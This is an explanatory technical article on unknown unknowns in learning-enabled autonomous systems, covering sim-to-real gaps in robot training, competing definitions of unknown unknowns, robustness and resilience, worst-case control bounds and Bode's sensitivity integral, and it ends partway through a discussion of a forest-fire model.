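# Unknown unknowns in learning-enabled autonomous systems: training for disturbances the designers did not anticipate

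## How does a learned controller work, and what can disturb it?

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine, such as a walking robot, a car or a drone, that acts without a human at the controls and relies at least partly on a rule learned through training. Engineers set up the training procedure, and a computer uses it to find the rule. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, cite successes such as four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and racing drones that beat human champions. Outside the laboratory, though, such machines run into conditions that appeared nowhere in their training or tests. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, name freezing rain as a source of unknown unknowns, which are conditions outside every description of uncertainty the designers used.

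### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant. For a walking robot, the plant includes the ground as well as the body, since each pushes on the other. The plant's state is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the body's height and speed. A policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. In a learned controller, the policy is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights.

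*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case, a small four-legged robot called Minitaur with eight motors. Its sensors measure the body's tilt, how fast that tilt is changing and the motor angles, twelve numbers in all. An on-board computer feeds these numbers through the network, which returns a desired pose for each leg. The motors move the legs, the body shifts, and the sensors take new readings. This cycle repeats about 150 to 200 times a second.

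The repetition keeps the robot upright. When the same researchers ran the motors on a fixed trotting pattern, with no correction from the sensors, the robot immediately lost its balance and sat down on its rear legs.

### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to find the weights. The designer writes a reward, which scores each time step, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total score over a trial. Tan and colleagues set the reward to the distance the robot moved forward, minus a small penalty for energy use. A trial ended after 1,000 steps (about six seconds) or as soon as the body tilted by more than 0.5 radians (29 degrees). Most training runs produced a gallop, although the reward didn't describe a gait.

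Training took up to seven million steps, which at that rate is nearly twelve hours of running. On a real robot, somebody would have had to pick it up after every fall, and each fall could have broken it. Training therefore took place in a simulator, where it took a little over three hours. Current simulators run thousands of simulated robots at once.

The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when the policy runs on the real plant. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this loss from the "reality gap", the difference between the simulator and the world. The distinction is useful because a policy can tolerate many simulator errors without losing performance.

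When a policy trained in the first version of the simulator was run on the real Minitaur robot, the robot fell immediately. Tan and colleagues found that the simulated motors performed too well and that the simulation had no delay, whereas on the real robot 15 to 19 milliseconds passed between a command and the sensor reading that showed its effect. After they corrected both problems, the robot galloped at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 in reality.

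Errors of this kind can be worse than random errors, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and behaviour that exploits a flaw in the simulated physics may score very well. Many teams respond with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical parameters at random during training.

### What the model leaves out

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the motion of a plant from one time step to the next as

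s(k+1) = A·s(k) + B·a(k) + f(s(k), a(k), d(k))

Here s(k) is the state at step k, a(k) is the action, and d(k) is the disturbance, an influence the controller does not choose. The designer knows the matrices A and B but not the last term, f, which is the model mismatch.

The walking robot of Mao and colleagues illustrates these terms. Its state has ten numbers: the body's height, three orientation angles, three velocities and three rates of rotation, all measured as differences from their targets. Its action has six numbers, which are in effect desired accelerations, three linear and three rotational. Each step lasts a thirtieth of a second.

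The term A·s(k) carries the body's current motion forward by one step. If the body is at its target height and sinking at 0.3 metres per second, it will be a centimetre too low one step later. The term B·a(k) adds the effect of the action. For example, an upward acceleration of 3 metres per second squared changes the vertical velocity by 0.1 metres per second over one step. The term f covers everything else. It includes the effect of the swinging legs, because the model treats the robot as a single rigid block. It also includes the effects of a wrong value for the robot's weight, a foot that slips and a kick from a bystander.

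In this form, the equation is true of any plant, because f is defined as the remainder. It becomes informative only when we assume something about f, such as a limit on its size.

### What counts as safe

A safety set is the collection of states in which the plant must stay. Mao and colleagues required their real robot to keep its body height within 0.12 metres of a 0.24-metre target and its forward speed within 0.6 metres per second of the commanded 0.35. Its body could therefore be between 0.12 and 0.36 metres off the ground, and it could move at any speed from 0.25 metres per second backwards to 0.95 forwards. A controller is safe in this sense if a robot that starts inside the limits never leaves them.

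Designers choose these limits. Cao and colleagues, a team with two of the same members, gave a simulated robot a tighter band for height (0.1 metres around the same target) and a wider one for speed (1 metre per second around a command of 1). Neither set of limits restricts how far the robot may roll to one side. "Safe" therefore means only that the plant stays within the chosen limits, and a robot can still behave undesirably within them.

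### One number instead of ten

Ten interacting numbers are too many to follow by hand. One is enough to show most of what a disturbance can do:

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + d(k)

Let x be the robot's sideways distance from its path, in any unit. Without control, x would stay the same from one step to the next. The policy corrects one tenth of the error at each step, a(k) = −0.1·x(k), so nine tenths remain.

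Now suppose that the robot is exactly on its path and somebody pushes it once, so that d(0) = 1 and every later d is zero. The push puts x at 1. At each step after that the policy removes a tenth of what is left:

| Steps after x reaches 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

After n steps, x is 0.9ⁿ. The error halves in about seven steps. After twenty steps, which take two thirds of a second at thirty steps a second, roughly an eighth of it remains. It never quite reaches zero, but it drops below one hundredth after 44 steps.

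### Four ways in

A force on the body is the easiest disturbance to picture. Mao and colleagues kicked their robot, shoved it from the side and dropped a weight of about four pounds on its back. In the one-number system, a force is d. It moves the robot but does not change the robot or the ground, so the policy's corrections work as well as before.

Ice, by contrast, changes what the corrections achieve. The most force a tyre can exert on the road is its load multiplied by the coefficient of friction. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) sets that coefficient at 0.9 for a dry road and 0.6 for rain, so rain removes a third of the force available for braking and steering together. A broken motor or a weak battery also changes the dynamics. If the motor in the one-number system delivers only half of each correction,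 the factor that multiplies the push at each step rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and 36% of the push remains after twenty steps instead of 12%. If a wiring fault reverses the correction, the factor becomes 1.1, and the push grows nearly sevenfold over the same twenty steps.

Third, a disturbance can enter through the sensors. If the sensor always reads one unit too high, the policy will steer the robot to x = −1 and hold it there, because the sensor reads zero at that position. Real sensor errors are more complicated. Aljalbout and colleagues note that they depend on motion, temperature and lighting, and that successive errors resemble each other, whereas many simulators add simple random noise of a fixed strength. Tan and colleagues left their robot's compass direction out of the policy's inputs because the measurement drifted too quickly.

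Finally, the computing and communication between sensor and motor can fail or fall behind. One disturbance Mao and colleagues report was a denial-of-service fault in the robot's own platform, which can result from slow task scheduling or blocked communication. Delay alone can destabilize a good controller. If the policy in the one-number system acts on readings fifteen steps old, the robot swings from side to side and the swings slowly die out. At sixteen steps, about half a second, each correction arrives so late that the swings grow without limit.

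The four categories overlap. A dropped weight first hits the system and then adds to its mass. A change in the dynamics can also be written as a force. For example, the half-strength motor is equivalent to the original system with d(k) = 0.05·x(k). But this term grows with the error, so a designer who had prepared only for pushes that don't depend on the error would misunderstand it. This is why the mismatch f in the full equation depends on the state and the action as well as on d.

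### Why learned policies are a special worry

All of this applies to hand-designed controllers too, but learning adds another difficulty. The one-number policy has a single setting, 0.1, so anybody can calculate its action at x = 3 or x = 3,000. The galloping network of Tan and colleagues has two hidden layers of 185 and 95 units, with roughly 20,000 weights. Training set those weights according to their results in the situations the simulated robot encountered. The network also returns an action for readings far from any it received in training, which engineers call out-of-distribution, but nobody chose that action and training never evaluated it.

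In a trotting experiment, policies that received all twelve readings did better in simulation than policies that received only four, but worse on the real robot. Tan and colleagues believe that, on the real robot, the policies with twelve readings more often encountered combinations of readings that training had not covered, but they did not test that explanation separately.

Learned policies can still be robust on average. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), a controller with a learned component survived 77% of a grid of disturbances, compared with 50% for a purely model-based one. According to the same paper, a learned policy's robustness depends strongly on its training objective and the disturbances it was trained on. It is hard to tell which disturbances will make a learned policy fail. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*,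 Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for weaknesses in some of the best learned walking controllers and found sequences of small disturbances that made them fail badly.

Sometimes a learned controller's failures can be found without a search. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a learned policy for the J-turn, a stunt in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. The policy is a schedule of commands that language-model agents tuned over repeated trials, all on dry asphalt and from the same starting state. Its reported success rate was 90.11%, but it completed the turn in only 18.7% of 1,152 simulated trials in other conditions.

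That comparison exaggerates the effect of the outside world, because the trials also varied the policy's own thresholds for switching from one phase of the turn to the next, and half of the threshold combinations never produced an acceptable turn. With the best combination, the car passed 56.2% of the time, still far below 90%, on a slightly stricter test that also required it to have stopped spinning and sliding. No trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, most likely because the suspension was still settling, which few people would have listed as a hazard.

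Ideally, designers could prove in advance that a policy is safe. But Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, argue that the complexity that makes these policies capable also limits confidence in them. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), mathematical verification can give rigorous guarantees, but its feasibility depends on the network, the model of the plant, and the complexity of the states and perturbations considered. Testing in simulation works better for large systems, but its conclusions are only as good as the sample of conditions. Both methods require someone to have specified the relevant disturbance beforehand, either for the proof or in the simulator.

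## What distinguishes an unknown unknown from a known uncertainty?

A team can plan for wind without knowing how hard it will blow, but cannot do so if it never considered wind at all. Economists and engineers drew versions of this distinction long before learned controllers existed, and the differences between their versions still cause confusion.

### Where the phrase comes from

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that people cannot measure. Burst bottles are a risk for a champagne maker, who can treat the loss as a fixed cost because the proportion that burst is nearly constant. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty, because there are too few similar decisions to work out the odds. Knight treats the distinction as one of degree, since hardly any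 case is exactly like others or completely without a basis for comparison.

The manufacturer still knows that the new capacity may either pay off or stand idle, and lacks only the odds. Barth and Schreft (2025) point out in *Black Swans and Financial Stability* that Knight never stated whether people facing uncertainty know the full set of possible events, although he implied that they do. They reserve "unknown unknown" for cases in which both the set and the probabilities are unknown.

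The phrase "unknown unknowns" became common in American weapons procurement. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and a year later a Fortune headline about the aircraft maker Lockheed used the shorthand "unk-unks". In 1979 the engineer E. D'Appolonia defined both terms for an inquiry into uranium mining in British Columbia. Known unknowns were conditions that engineers could anticipate but not quantify, and unknown unknowns were conditions that neither experience nor theory gave them reason to expect.

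Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002. Asked about the lack of evidence linking Iraq's government to the supply of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, he classified what is known and unknown, ending with unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know".

### What engineers lose as they know less

Known uncertainty comes in several grades, and a robot described by one number, its distance x from the path, can illustrate what information is missing in each. The distance follows x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + d(k), where d(k) is the disturbance at time step k, and there are thirty time steps a second. Suppose the robot is safe as long as x stays between −1 and 1.

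The best-informed designers know the distribution of the pushes. If each push is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the variance v of x settles where v = 0.81·v + 0.01, which gives x a standard deviation of 0.23. The safety limit is 4.36 standard deviations from zero. On average, the robot is beyond it at about one step in 76,000, or one step per 42 minutes of running, and the designers can decide whether that rate is acceptable.

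The noise may instead follow a bell curve whose mean and variance nobody has identified, which is Mao and colleagues' example of a known unknown. Not knowing these parameters matters more than it may seem. If the true standard deviation is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the robot is beyond the limit at one step in 273, or about once every nine seconds. But the parameters can be estimated from data. Two hundred measured pushes typically give the standard deviation to within about 5%, provided that the pushes keep coming from the same curve.

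Often designers cannot justify any particular curve and know only a limit, for example that no push exceeds 0.1 in either direction. All the pushes within that limit form an uncertainty set, which is the collection of disturbances or models for which engineers prove a guarantee. Without frequencies, the designers cannot calculate how often x will exceed 0.5, but they can prove that a robot that starts within its limits stays within them. If x is at most 1, the next x is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the same holds on the negative side. This proof is impossible with the bell curve, which has no largest push. The guarantee can be overly cautious, because it must cover a push of 0.1 in the same direction at every step even if real wind never blows like that.

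An uncertainty set can also contain models. If the motor may deliver anything from half to all of each correction, the factor lies between 0.9 and 0.95, and the same argument now covers pushes of only up to 0.05. Widening the set in one direction means narrowing it in another, so designers have a reason to keep it close to the model they believe. Barth and Schreft criticise economists' use of robust control because it prepares for the worst case among models near the believed one, which leads to fine-tuning and does not address large departures.

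Designers may instead know what kind of fault to expect but not when it will occur. Suppose they know that the wiring may reverse, changing the factor from 0.9 to 1.1. They have both models but don't know which one applies at the moment. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Rapid Model Recovery* (2018) describes a method for handling abrupt changes by comparing the model's predictions with measurements. When the two diverge, the method corrects as few terms of the old model as possible, which takes less data than building a new one. Small divergences are ambiguous, however. At x = 0.4, the healthy model predicts 0.36 and the reversed plant moves to 0.44, but an ordinary push could just as well cause that gap of 0.08.

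These grades do not form a strict order, because a team may know a disturbance's probability distribution but not its bounds, or the reverse. In every grade, though, someone has specified what form the disturbance will take.

Suppose the sensor readings arrive sixteen steps late, which is enough to make the robot's swings grow without limit, and nobody considered delay in the design. The proof that x stays within 1 contains no mistake, but its premise is no longer true, and this is hard to notice at first. Acting on old readings has the same effect as a push of 0.1·x(k) − 0.1·x(k−16). As long as x stays between −0.5 and 0.5, that push is no larger than 0.1, so an engineer who checked only the size of the pushes would find nothing wrong until the swings had grown. A larger sample of pushes from the robot without the delay would not have helped either, because the model did not include the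 age of the readings.

### Definitions that disagree

Researchers who study autonomous systems don't agree on what "unknown unknowns" covers. Cao and colleagues define them as outcomes or circumstances that nobody knows in advance or can predict, and that have "almost zero historical data". Known unknowns have adequate data. Their example is a freeze in central Illinois in 2022 that caused many car crashes. Mao and colleagues use the milder wording "hard-to-simulate and hard-to-predict" and add an internal source, the neural network itself, with its enormous number of weights and its random factors.

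Missing data is a poor criterion for an unknown unknown. A newly designed motor has no failure record, yet any engineer can list "motor stops" as a possible failure. Freezing rain has a long record and forecasters warn of it, so it can be an unknown unknown only for somebody who did not use that record. Cao and colleagues then give an even narrower formal definition, in which the disturbance stays between two fixed bounds and follows a distribution whose parameters change at random at every step. Such a disturbance belongs to a bounded set, so it is a known unknown in the sense used above.

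Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, define an unknown unknown as a state that the agent does not know exists. The states it does know about form its aware domain, and it has an estimate of the future reward from each. All other states form its unaware domain. Once the agent reaches an unknown unknown, that state permanently joins the aware domain. Their example is a spacecraft that has explored only its home planet and then leaves it. A related idea in economic theory, "reverse Bayesianism", models how people's beliefs change as they become aware of new possibilities.

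This definition is exact, but it suits a machine that moves through a finite list of places better than it suits a car or a walking robot. If a car's state consists of its position, speed and heading, all three can have familiar values on ice while the next state differs from the usual one. Ice under a familiar state does not count as an unknown unknown in the model of Zhu and colleagues, because the rules that lead from one state to the next stay the same from trial to trial. A neural network also has no list with missing entries, since it returns an action for any reading.

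*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) treats unknown unknowns as changes in the rules. They are scenarios that were absent from development and testing and that change the system's dynamics without shifting the distribution of its data. This can happen to the one-number robot. Suppose a fault makes the motor overcorrect so strongly that the factor becomes −0.9. The robot now tends to jump from one side of the path to the other at every step. Its variance still settles where v = 0.81·v + 0.01, and with pushes from the same bell curve, a histogram of its positions looks exactly as it did before. Only the relation between one position and the next has changed. Pairs of successive positions do have a new distribution, so whether the data have "shifted" depends on which data one compares.

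Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, define unknown unknowns as data points outside the distribution of known data, which Banerjee and Gupta's definition excludes. Black ice that looks like wet asphalt would meet only Banerjee and Gupta's definition, while snow that hides the lane markings on a road with good grip would meet only that of Rajendran and colleagues. Ray (2026), in *Beyond a Single Signal*, describes unknown unknowns more broadly as structural anomalies that violate the learned model's assumptions, which could include both examples.

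Research on resilience starts from what designers can foresee. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, call an event anticipated if it can be predicted from past events or a reasoned threat analysis. An unanticipated event is one that nobody can predict "with any specificity", a phrase they take from earlier work on communication networks. The qualification is useful because anyone can predict that something will go wrong with a mobile network in the next ten years, but an engineer cannot use that prediction to decide what to build.

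In classification, "unknown unknown" has a separate meaning. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call a model's low-confidence errors known unknowns and its high-confidence errors unknown unknowns. In their example, a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. This error counts as an unknown unknown even though the people involved know that white dogs exist, and the paper's search method depends on a person or other source that can supply the right label. Many control policies return an action with no confidence score, so this meaning does not apply to them directly.

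### Four hard cases

Leaving classification aside, the definitions give conflicting verdicts on the same events:

| Event | Cao and Mao: little data, hard to predict | Zhu: state outside the aware domain | Banerjee and Gupta: new dynamics, same data distribution | Matthiesen: no specific prediction possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing rain, car trained on dry roads | Yes by their own example, doubtful by their wording | Only if the car slides into a new state | Yes, while the readings look normal | No, forecasters predict it |
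| Drone loses its cargo in flight | No, it is easy to simulate | Only if the jolt leads to a new state | Only if untested and invisible in the distribution of readings | No |
| Two known faults at once | Often, as few pairs have a record | Only if they lead to a new state | Yes, if untested and the readings look normal | No, if analysts could have listed the pair |
| Hazard known only to another team | No, the data exist | Yes, if it is a state the agent has not met | Yes, if untested and the readings look normal | No |

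In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Madala and Do describe a case similar to the freezing-rain one. A car has not been trained for snow, because snow is improbable where it operates, and then snow falls. They call this an unknown unknown for the vehicle, although its engineers may know all about snow. They argue that the engineers, the vehicle and each learned model inside it have separate unknowns. For instance, a pedestrian is unknown to a model that only recognises traffic signs, but not to a car that has a second model for pedestrians.

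The lost cargo looks like the easiest case, but even here a description can fail in its details. When a 2-kilogram drone loses a 1-kilogram parcel, its motors briefly keep producing enough thrust for 3 kilograms, and the drone accelerates upwards at half the acceleration of gravity. If training covered every total mass from 2 to 3 kilograms but kept the mass constant during each flight, it included the masses before and after the accident but never the change from one to the other.

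Two known faults can together cause a failure that neither causes alone. If the one-number robot acts on readings ten steps old, it swings from side to side, but the swings die out. If its motor delivers twice the intended correction, the robot returns to its path faster. With both faults, the swings grow without limit. A team could test each fault thoroughly on its own and miss this. Twenty known faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, not counting differences in order or timing. Knight wrote of everyday decisions that "only an infinite intelligence could grasp all the possible combinations".

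A hazard known to another team is the easiest kind of unknown to remove, since it may take only a conversation. Madala and Do expect engineers from varied backgrounds and regions to overlook fewer hazards, though still some. Sometimes engineers have the relevant knowledge but don't act on it. They know that pedestrians differ in race, for example, but may assume that the pedestrian detector will work for everyone and never check. Madala and Do call this an "unknown known", though the detector performs as badly as it would if the engineers hadn't known.

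### Does naming one make it known?

Giving an example of an unknown unknown seems to make it a known one. Once Mao and colleagues have named freezing rain, they know about it, so a trial on an icy road tests something known. Taken strictly, this would mean that nobody could ever give an example of an unknown unknown or run an experiment on one.

The puzzle arises because the phrase "unknown unknown" doesn't specify to whom something is unknown, or when. The word "abroad" is similar, since whether Lisbon is abroad depends on where the speaker lives, and the answer can change if the speaker moves. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the best-known illustration. As the writer Nassim Taleb observed, they were a complete surprise to many people but not to those who planned them. Barth and Schreft, who cite the example, try to avoid this relativity by asking whether an event overturned the common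 understanding of what is possible. That is reasonable for a financial system, which everybody shares. For a robot, the relevant understanding is its design team's, because that understanding shaped the controller.

Learning about a hazard changes what a team knows, but not how a controller with fixed weights behaves. Suppose a team trains a car on dry roads, reads about black ice the next day and retrains the car on simulated ice three months later. Until the retraining, the team knows about ice but the car's policy is no better prepared for it. Even afterward, ice is only a known unknown, because the team must still guess how slippery it will be. According to Madala and Do, an unknown unknown usually becomes a known unknown once exposed, and sometimes a known known if the team has enough expertise.

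People can also refer to a group without describing its members. A biologist can say that the deep sea contains undiscovered species without being able to describe any of them. Similarly, the phrase "whatever is not on our list" is meaningful, but it doesn't describe anything specific enough for an engineer to simulate.

If a team declared that d may be any number, no push would lie outside its description. But no controller of limited strength could then guarantee safety, because a large enough push would always carry the robot over the limit. A useful description therefore has to rule out some pushes, and those pushes may still happen.

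### A working definition

The cases above suggest defining an unknown unknown relative to a team, a date and a disturbance family, which is the full set of disturbances that a training or verification procedure can produce or represent. Let F be everything the team had described by that date, including the disturbances and plant models in its simulators, proofs and tests. A condition is an unknown unknown for the team's system at that date if nothing in F affects the plant, its sensors or its computers the way the condition does.

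Whether a disturbance counts as an unknown unknown depends on its effect on the system, regardless of its cause. If a dog bumps the one-number robot with a push of 0.08, the proof for pushes up to 0.1 covers it, even if nobody on the team ever thought of dogs. A gust of wind that produces a push of 0.3 is outside the proof. In ordinary speech, that gust would not be an unknown unknown, because the team had thought of wind. It is still one for the controller, because nobody proved or tested anything about a push of that size.

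A bell curve raises a technical difficulty because it gives every push some probability, and so seems to leave nothing outside F. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a push of 1 or more in either direction has a probability of about 1.5 in 10²³ at each step. At thirty steps a second, the average wait for one would be some 70 trillion years. If such a push does occur, the sensible conclusion is that the curve was wrong. A workable definition therefore has to treat conditions that the description gives a negligible probability as outside F, and the team must choose the threshold.

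An unknown unknown need not be harmful, because a learned model may handle a situation that its makers did not anticipate and its training data did not include. Madala and Do explain that ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, classifies scenarios by whether they are known and, separately, by whether they are hazardous.

The same test can apply to one part of F at a time. Experiments are possible because testers can keep a disturbance they know about out of training, which makes it unknown relative to the training family alone. The definition works best where F is explicit, as in a simulator with stated ranges for mass and friction. For a policy that learned from thousands of hours of recorded driving, nobody can say exactly what F contains, so the boundary is vague.

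### Chance, ignorance and rarity

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can shrink as data arrive. An urn in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* illustrates both. One man knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, while another knows it holds three red balls for each black one. Both are uncertain about the next ball, but the first man is also uncertain about the proportions. He can reduce his uncertainty about the proportions by repeatedly drawing a ball and putting it back. After 1,000 draws, he will know the share of red balls to within two or three percentage points.

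Neither man has allowed for a wasp in the urn. Their uncertainty about the wasp is epistemic in the broad sense, because it comes from ignorance, but a calculation of epistemic uncertainty will not show it, because the calculation only measures doubt among the possibilities on the list. In Bayesian statistics, each new observation multiplies the earlier probability of a hypothesis, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The first man's 1,000 draws have therefore made him more confident without preparing him for the wasp.

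Rare events also differ from unknown unknowns. Somebody can call a flood a hundred-year flood only if they have a probability for it, and so a description of it. Barth and Schreft write that rarity can characterise only events that people already expect to occur now and then. Rare events still cause trouble in training. Matthiesen and colleagues prove that an event's contribution to the average loss, the quantity that most learning methods minimise, goes to zero along with its probability. A failure with a thousand times the loss of an ordinary error and a probability of one in ten million adds a hundredth of one percent to the average. Designers can correct for this by simulating the failure more often or giving it more weight, but only if they have a description of it.

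Matthiesen and colleagues argue that an unanticipated event can essentially be anticipated if it is not rare. That may be true of mobile networks, which have decades of operating history, but it is less convincing for a new machine. In the J-turn simulations of Chandra Shekar and colleagues, every run that started half a second in failed, yet few designers would have anticipated that.

### Robustness and resilience

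A robust controller keeps the plant within its limits throughout a stated uncertainty set. Resilience is a looser and more ambitious requirement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted by Matthiesen and colleagues, defines it as maintaining essential functions under adverse conditions, even in a degraded state, and recovering in the time the mission allows. Matthiesen and colleagues add that resilient systems, unlike merely robust ones, can cope with unanticipated causes of failure. They doubt that a strategy based mainly on lists of threats can achieve this. They advise making few and very general assumptions about the environment, and ensuring that the system still functions when those assumptions fail.

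Suppose the one-number robot is on its path when a single push of 3 arrives. The robot is robust to pushes of up to 0.1, so this one lies far outside the set, and x jumps to 3. If no further push follows, x is back within the limit of 1 after eleven steps, about a third of a second. The robot was resilient to that push but not safe, because it left its limits. Leaving them briefly would be acceptable for some machines, but not for a car beside a cliff.

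Barth and Schreft call the point past which a system is too damaged to function a "cliff". They define resilience as withstanding a shock without damage that compromises viability, which would exclude a walking robot that has fallen and cannot get up. The definition does not require a return to the old state, so a robot that limps home on three legs would qualify.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, doubt that learned systems can provide resilience on their own. They write that such systems handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but they want human judgement to remain available for "systemic surprises" that exceed earlier modelling assumptions. People may have time to step in during a power grid crisis, but not when a robot is correcting its balance thirty times a second. Sharma and Pursiainen would fully automate tasks that are too fast for people, within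 preset safety limits.

Even resilience depends on assumptions. The one-number robot recovers from the push of 3 only because its motor and sensor still work. If the same push also reversed the wiring, x would grow by a tenth at every step, and the robot would never recover.

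## What can control theory guarantee against a disturbance nobody described?

Some guarantees in control theory hold for every disturbance up to a given size, including those nobody imagined, as long as the plant behaves as modeled. Stronger guarantees require stronger assumptions.

### A worst-case bound

Take again the robot whose distance from its path follows x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + d(k), and suppose that no push exceeds some number w in either direction. A robot that starts on its path is at most w away after one step. After two steps it is at most 0.9w + w = 1.9w away, and after n steps at most

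w·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10w·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which is always less than 10w. The order, direction and cause of the pushes make no difference. No smaller bound would be correct, because a steady push of w brings the robot as close to 10w as we like. At that distance the policy's correction, a tenth of 10w, exactly cancels the push.

With w = 0.1, the bound equals the robot's safety limit of 1. If a steady wind pushes with 0.15, 50% more than the designers assumed, the robot moves toward 1.5 and crosses the limit at the eleventh step, a little over a third of a second after the wind begins. It stays outside the limit for as long as the wind lasts. A disturbance outside the uncertainty set voids the proof, but it does not always make the robot unsafe. A single push of 0.15 would move the robot only to 0.15, and pushes of that size in alternating directions would leave it swinging by about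 0.08 to either side.

The number 10 is the gain of the controlled robot, the largest possible ratio of the size of the response to the size of the disturbance, and it is the same for small and large pushes. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) is part of research on keeping this kind of gain finite when the level of disturbance is unknown and the model is partly wrong. If the gain is finite, the response to a push of unforeseen size is at most the gain times the size of the push. But the team still needs a value for w to know whether x will stay within 1. The gain also depends on the plant. If the motor delivers half of each correction, the gain rises from 10 to 20, and if the wiring is reversed, no finite gain exists.

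Robust control extends this reasoning to plants with many interacting variables and to whole sets of models. Its best-known form for arbitrary disturbances is H-infinity control, in which the designer looks for the controller that performs best when all future disturbances are the worst possible. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues call this approach "overly pessimistic" in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019). But because the design assumes the worst case, its guarantee covers everything in the uncertainty set. Outside the set, the proof doesn't establish whether the controller will work or fail. Proofs for backup controllers, which take over near the edge of the safety set, also depend on an assumed limit, in their case on the mismatch between the model and the real system.

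### Where the fragility goes

A theorem by the engineer Hendrik Bode shows that, for a large class of control loops, a team cannot get around this by making the controller protect more strongly against every disturbance.

The theorem concerns the sensitivity function S, which compares a disturbance's effect with and without feedback at each frequency. Where |S| is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the effect, and where |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. Bode showed that

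∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

where ω is the frequency. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, report that the engineer Gunter Stein described it as "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

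The equation holds if the loop is linear and unchanging in time, the loop is stable with feedback, and the plant and controller together are stable without it. The plant and controller together must also have at least two more poles than zeros, which means their response weakens quickly enough as frequency rises. If this last condition fails, the area of improvement can exceed the area of deterioration. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example in which the difference is π/2.

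The tradeoff is worse for plants that run away without control, because the integral becomes π times the sum of their growth rates. Suppose a balancing machine's tilt grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every half second. Its growth rate is 2 per second, so the integral is 2π. If feedback has no effect above 20 radians per second (about three cycles per second), ln|S| must average 0.31 below that frequency. The loop therefore amplifies disturbances by a typical factor of 1.37 across its working range, and reducing the amplification at some frequencies increases it at others.

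Emami-Naeini and de Roover treat discrete time in a companion paper with the same main title, and there too the constraint depends on the plant's unstable modes. The one-number robot has none, since without control it simply stays where the last push left it. Its areas cancel exactly, whatever share of the error the policy corrects at each step:

| Share of error corrected per step | Distance under a steady push of w | Swing under alternating pushes, compared with no control | Longest delay it survives |
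|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10w | 5% larger | 15 steps |
| 0.5 | 2w | 33% larger | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 1.1w | 82% larger | 1 step |

Against pushes alone, the strongest correction, 0.9, is the best of the three. It cuts the worst-case distance from 10w to 1.1w, and alternating pushes do little harm even though feedback nearly doubles their effect. A team that tuned its robot against strong winds and never thought about delay would therefore choose 0.9. The last column shows that a lag of two steps, a fifteenth of a second, would then make the swings grow without limit. The amplification of alternating pushes and the sensitivity to delay are related. As Emami-Naeini and de Roover explain, a high peak in |S| means that the loop is close to instability, so a small error in the model can make it unstable.

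Bode's integral is a theorem about linear systems, so it doesn't strictly apply to a walking robot with a neural network, which is far from linear and whose feet keep striking the ground. It is plausible that unforeseen disturbances will fall at the amplified frequencies, since a sensible engineer puts the amplification where few disturbances are expected, but this is an inference about design and doesn't follow from the theorem.

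Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, make a broader claim about designed systems, based on a model of a forest. The forest is a 32-by-32 grid whose sites each hold a tree or are bare. One spark lands, more probably in some regions than in others, and if it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of sites that still have trees after the fire. If trees grow at random, the yield collapses once the forest is dense enough for fire to cross it. A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can reach a yield above 0.9 by placing many firebreaks where sparks are likely and leaving large unbroken stands elsewhere.

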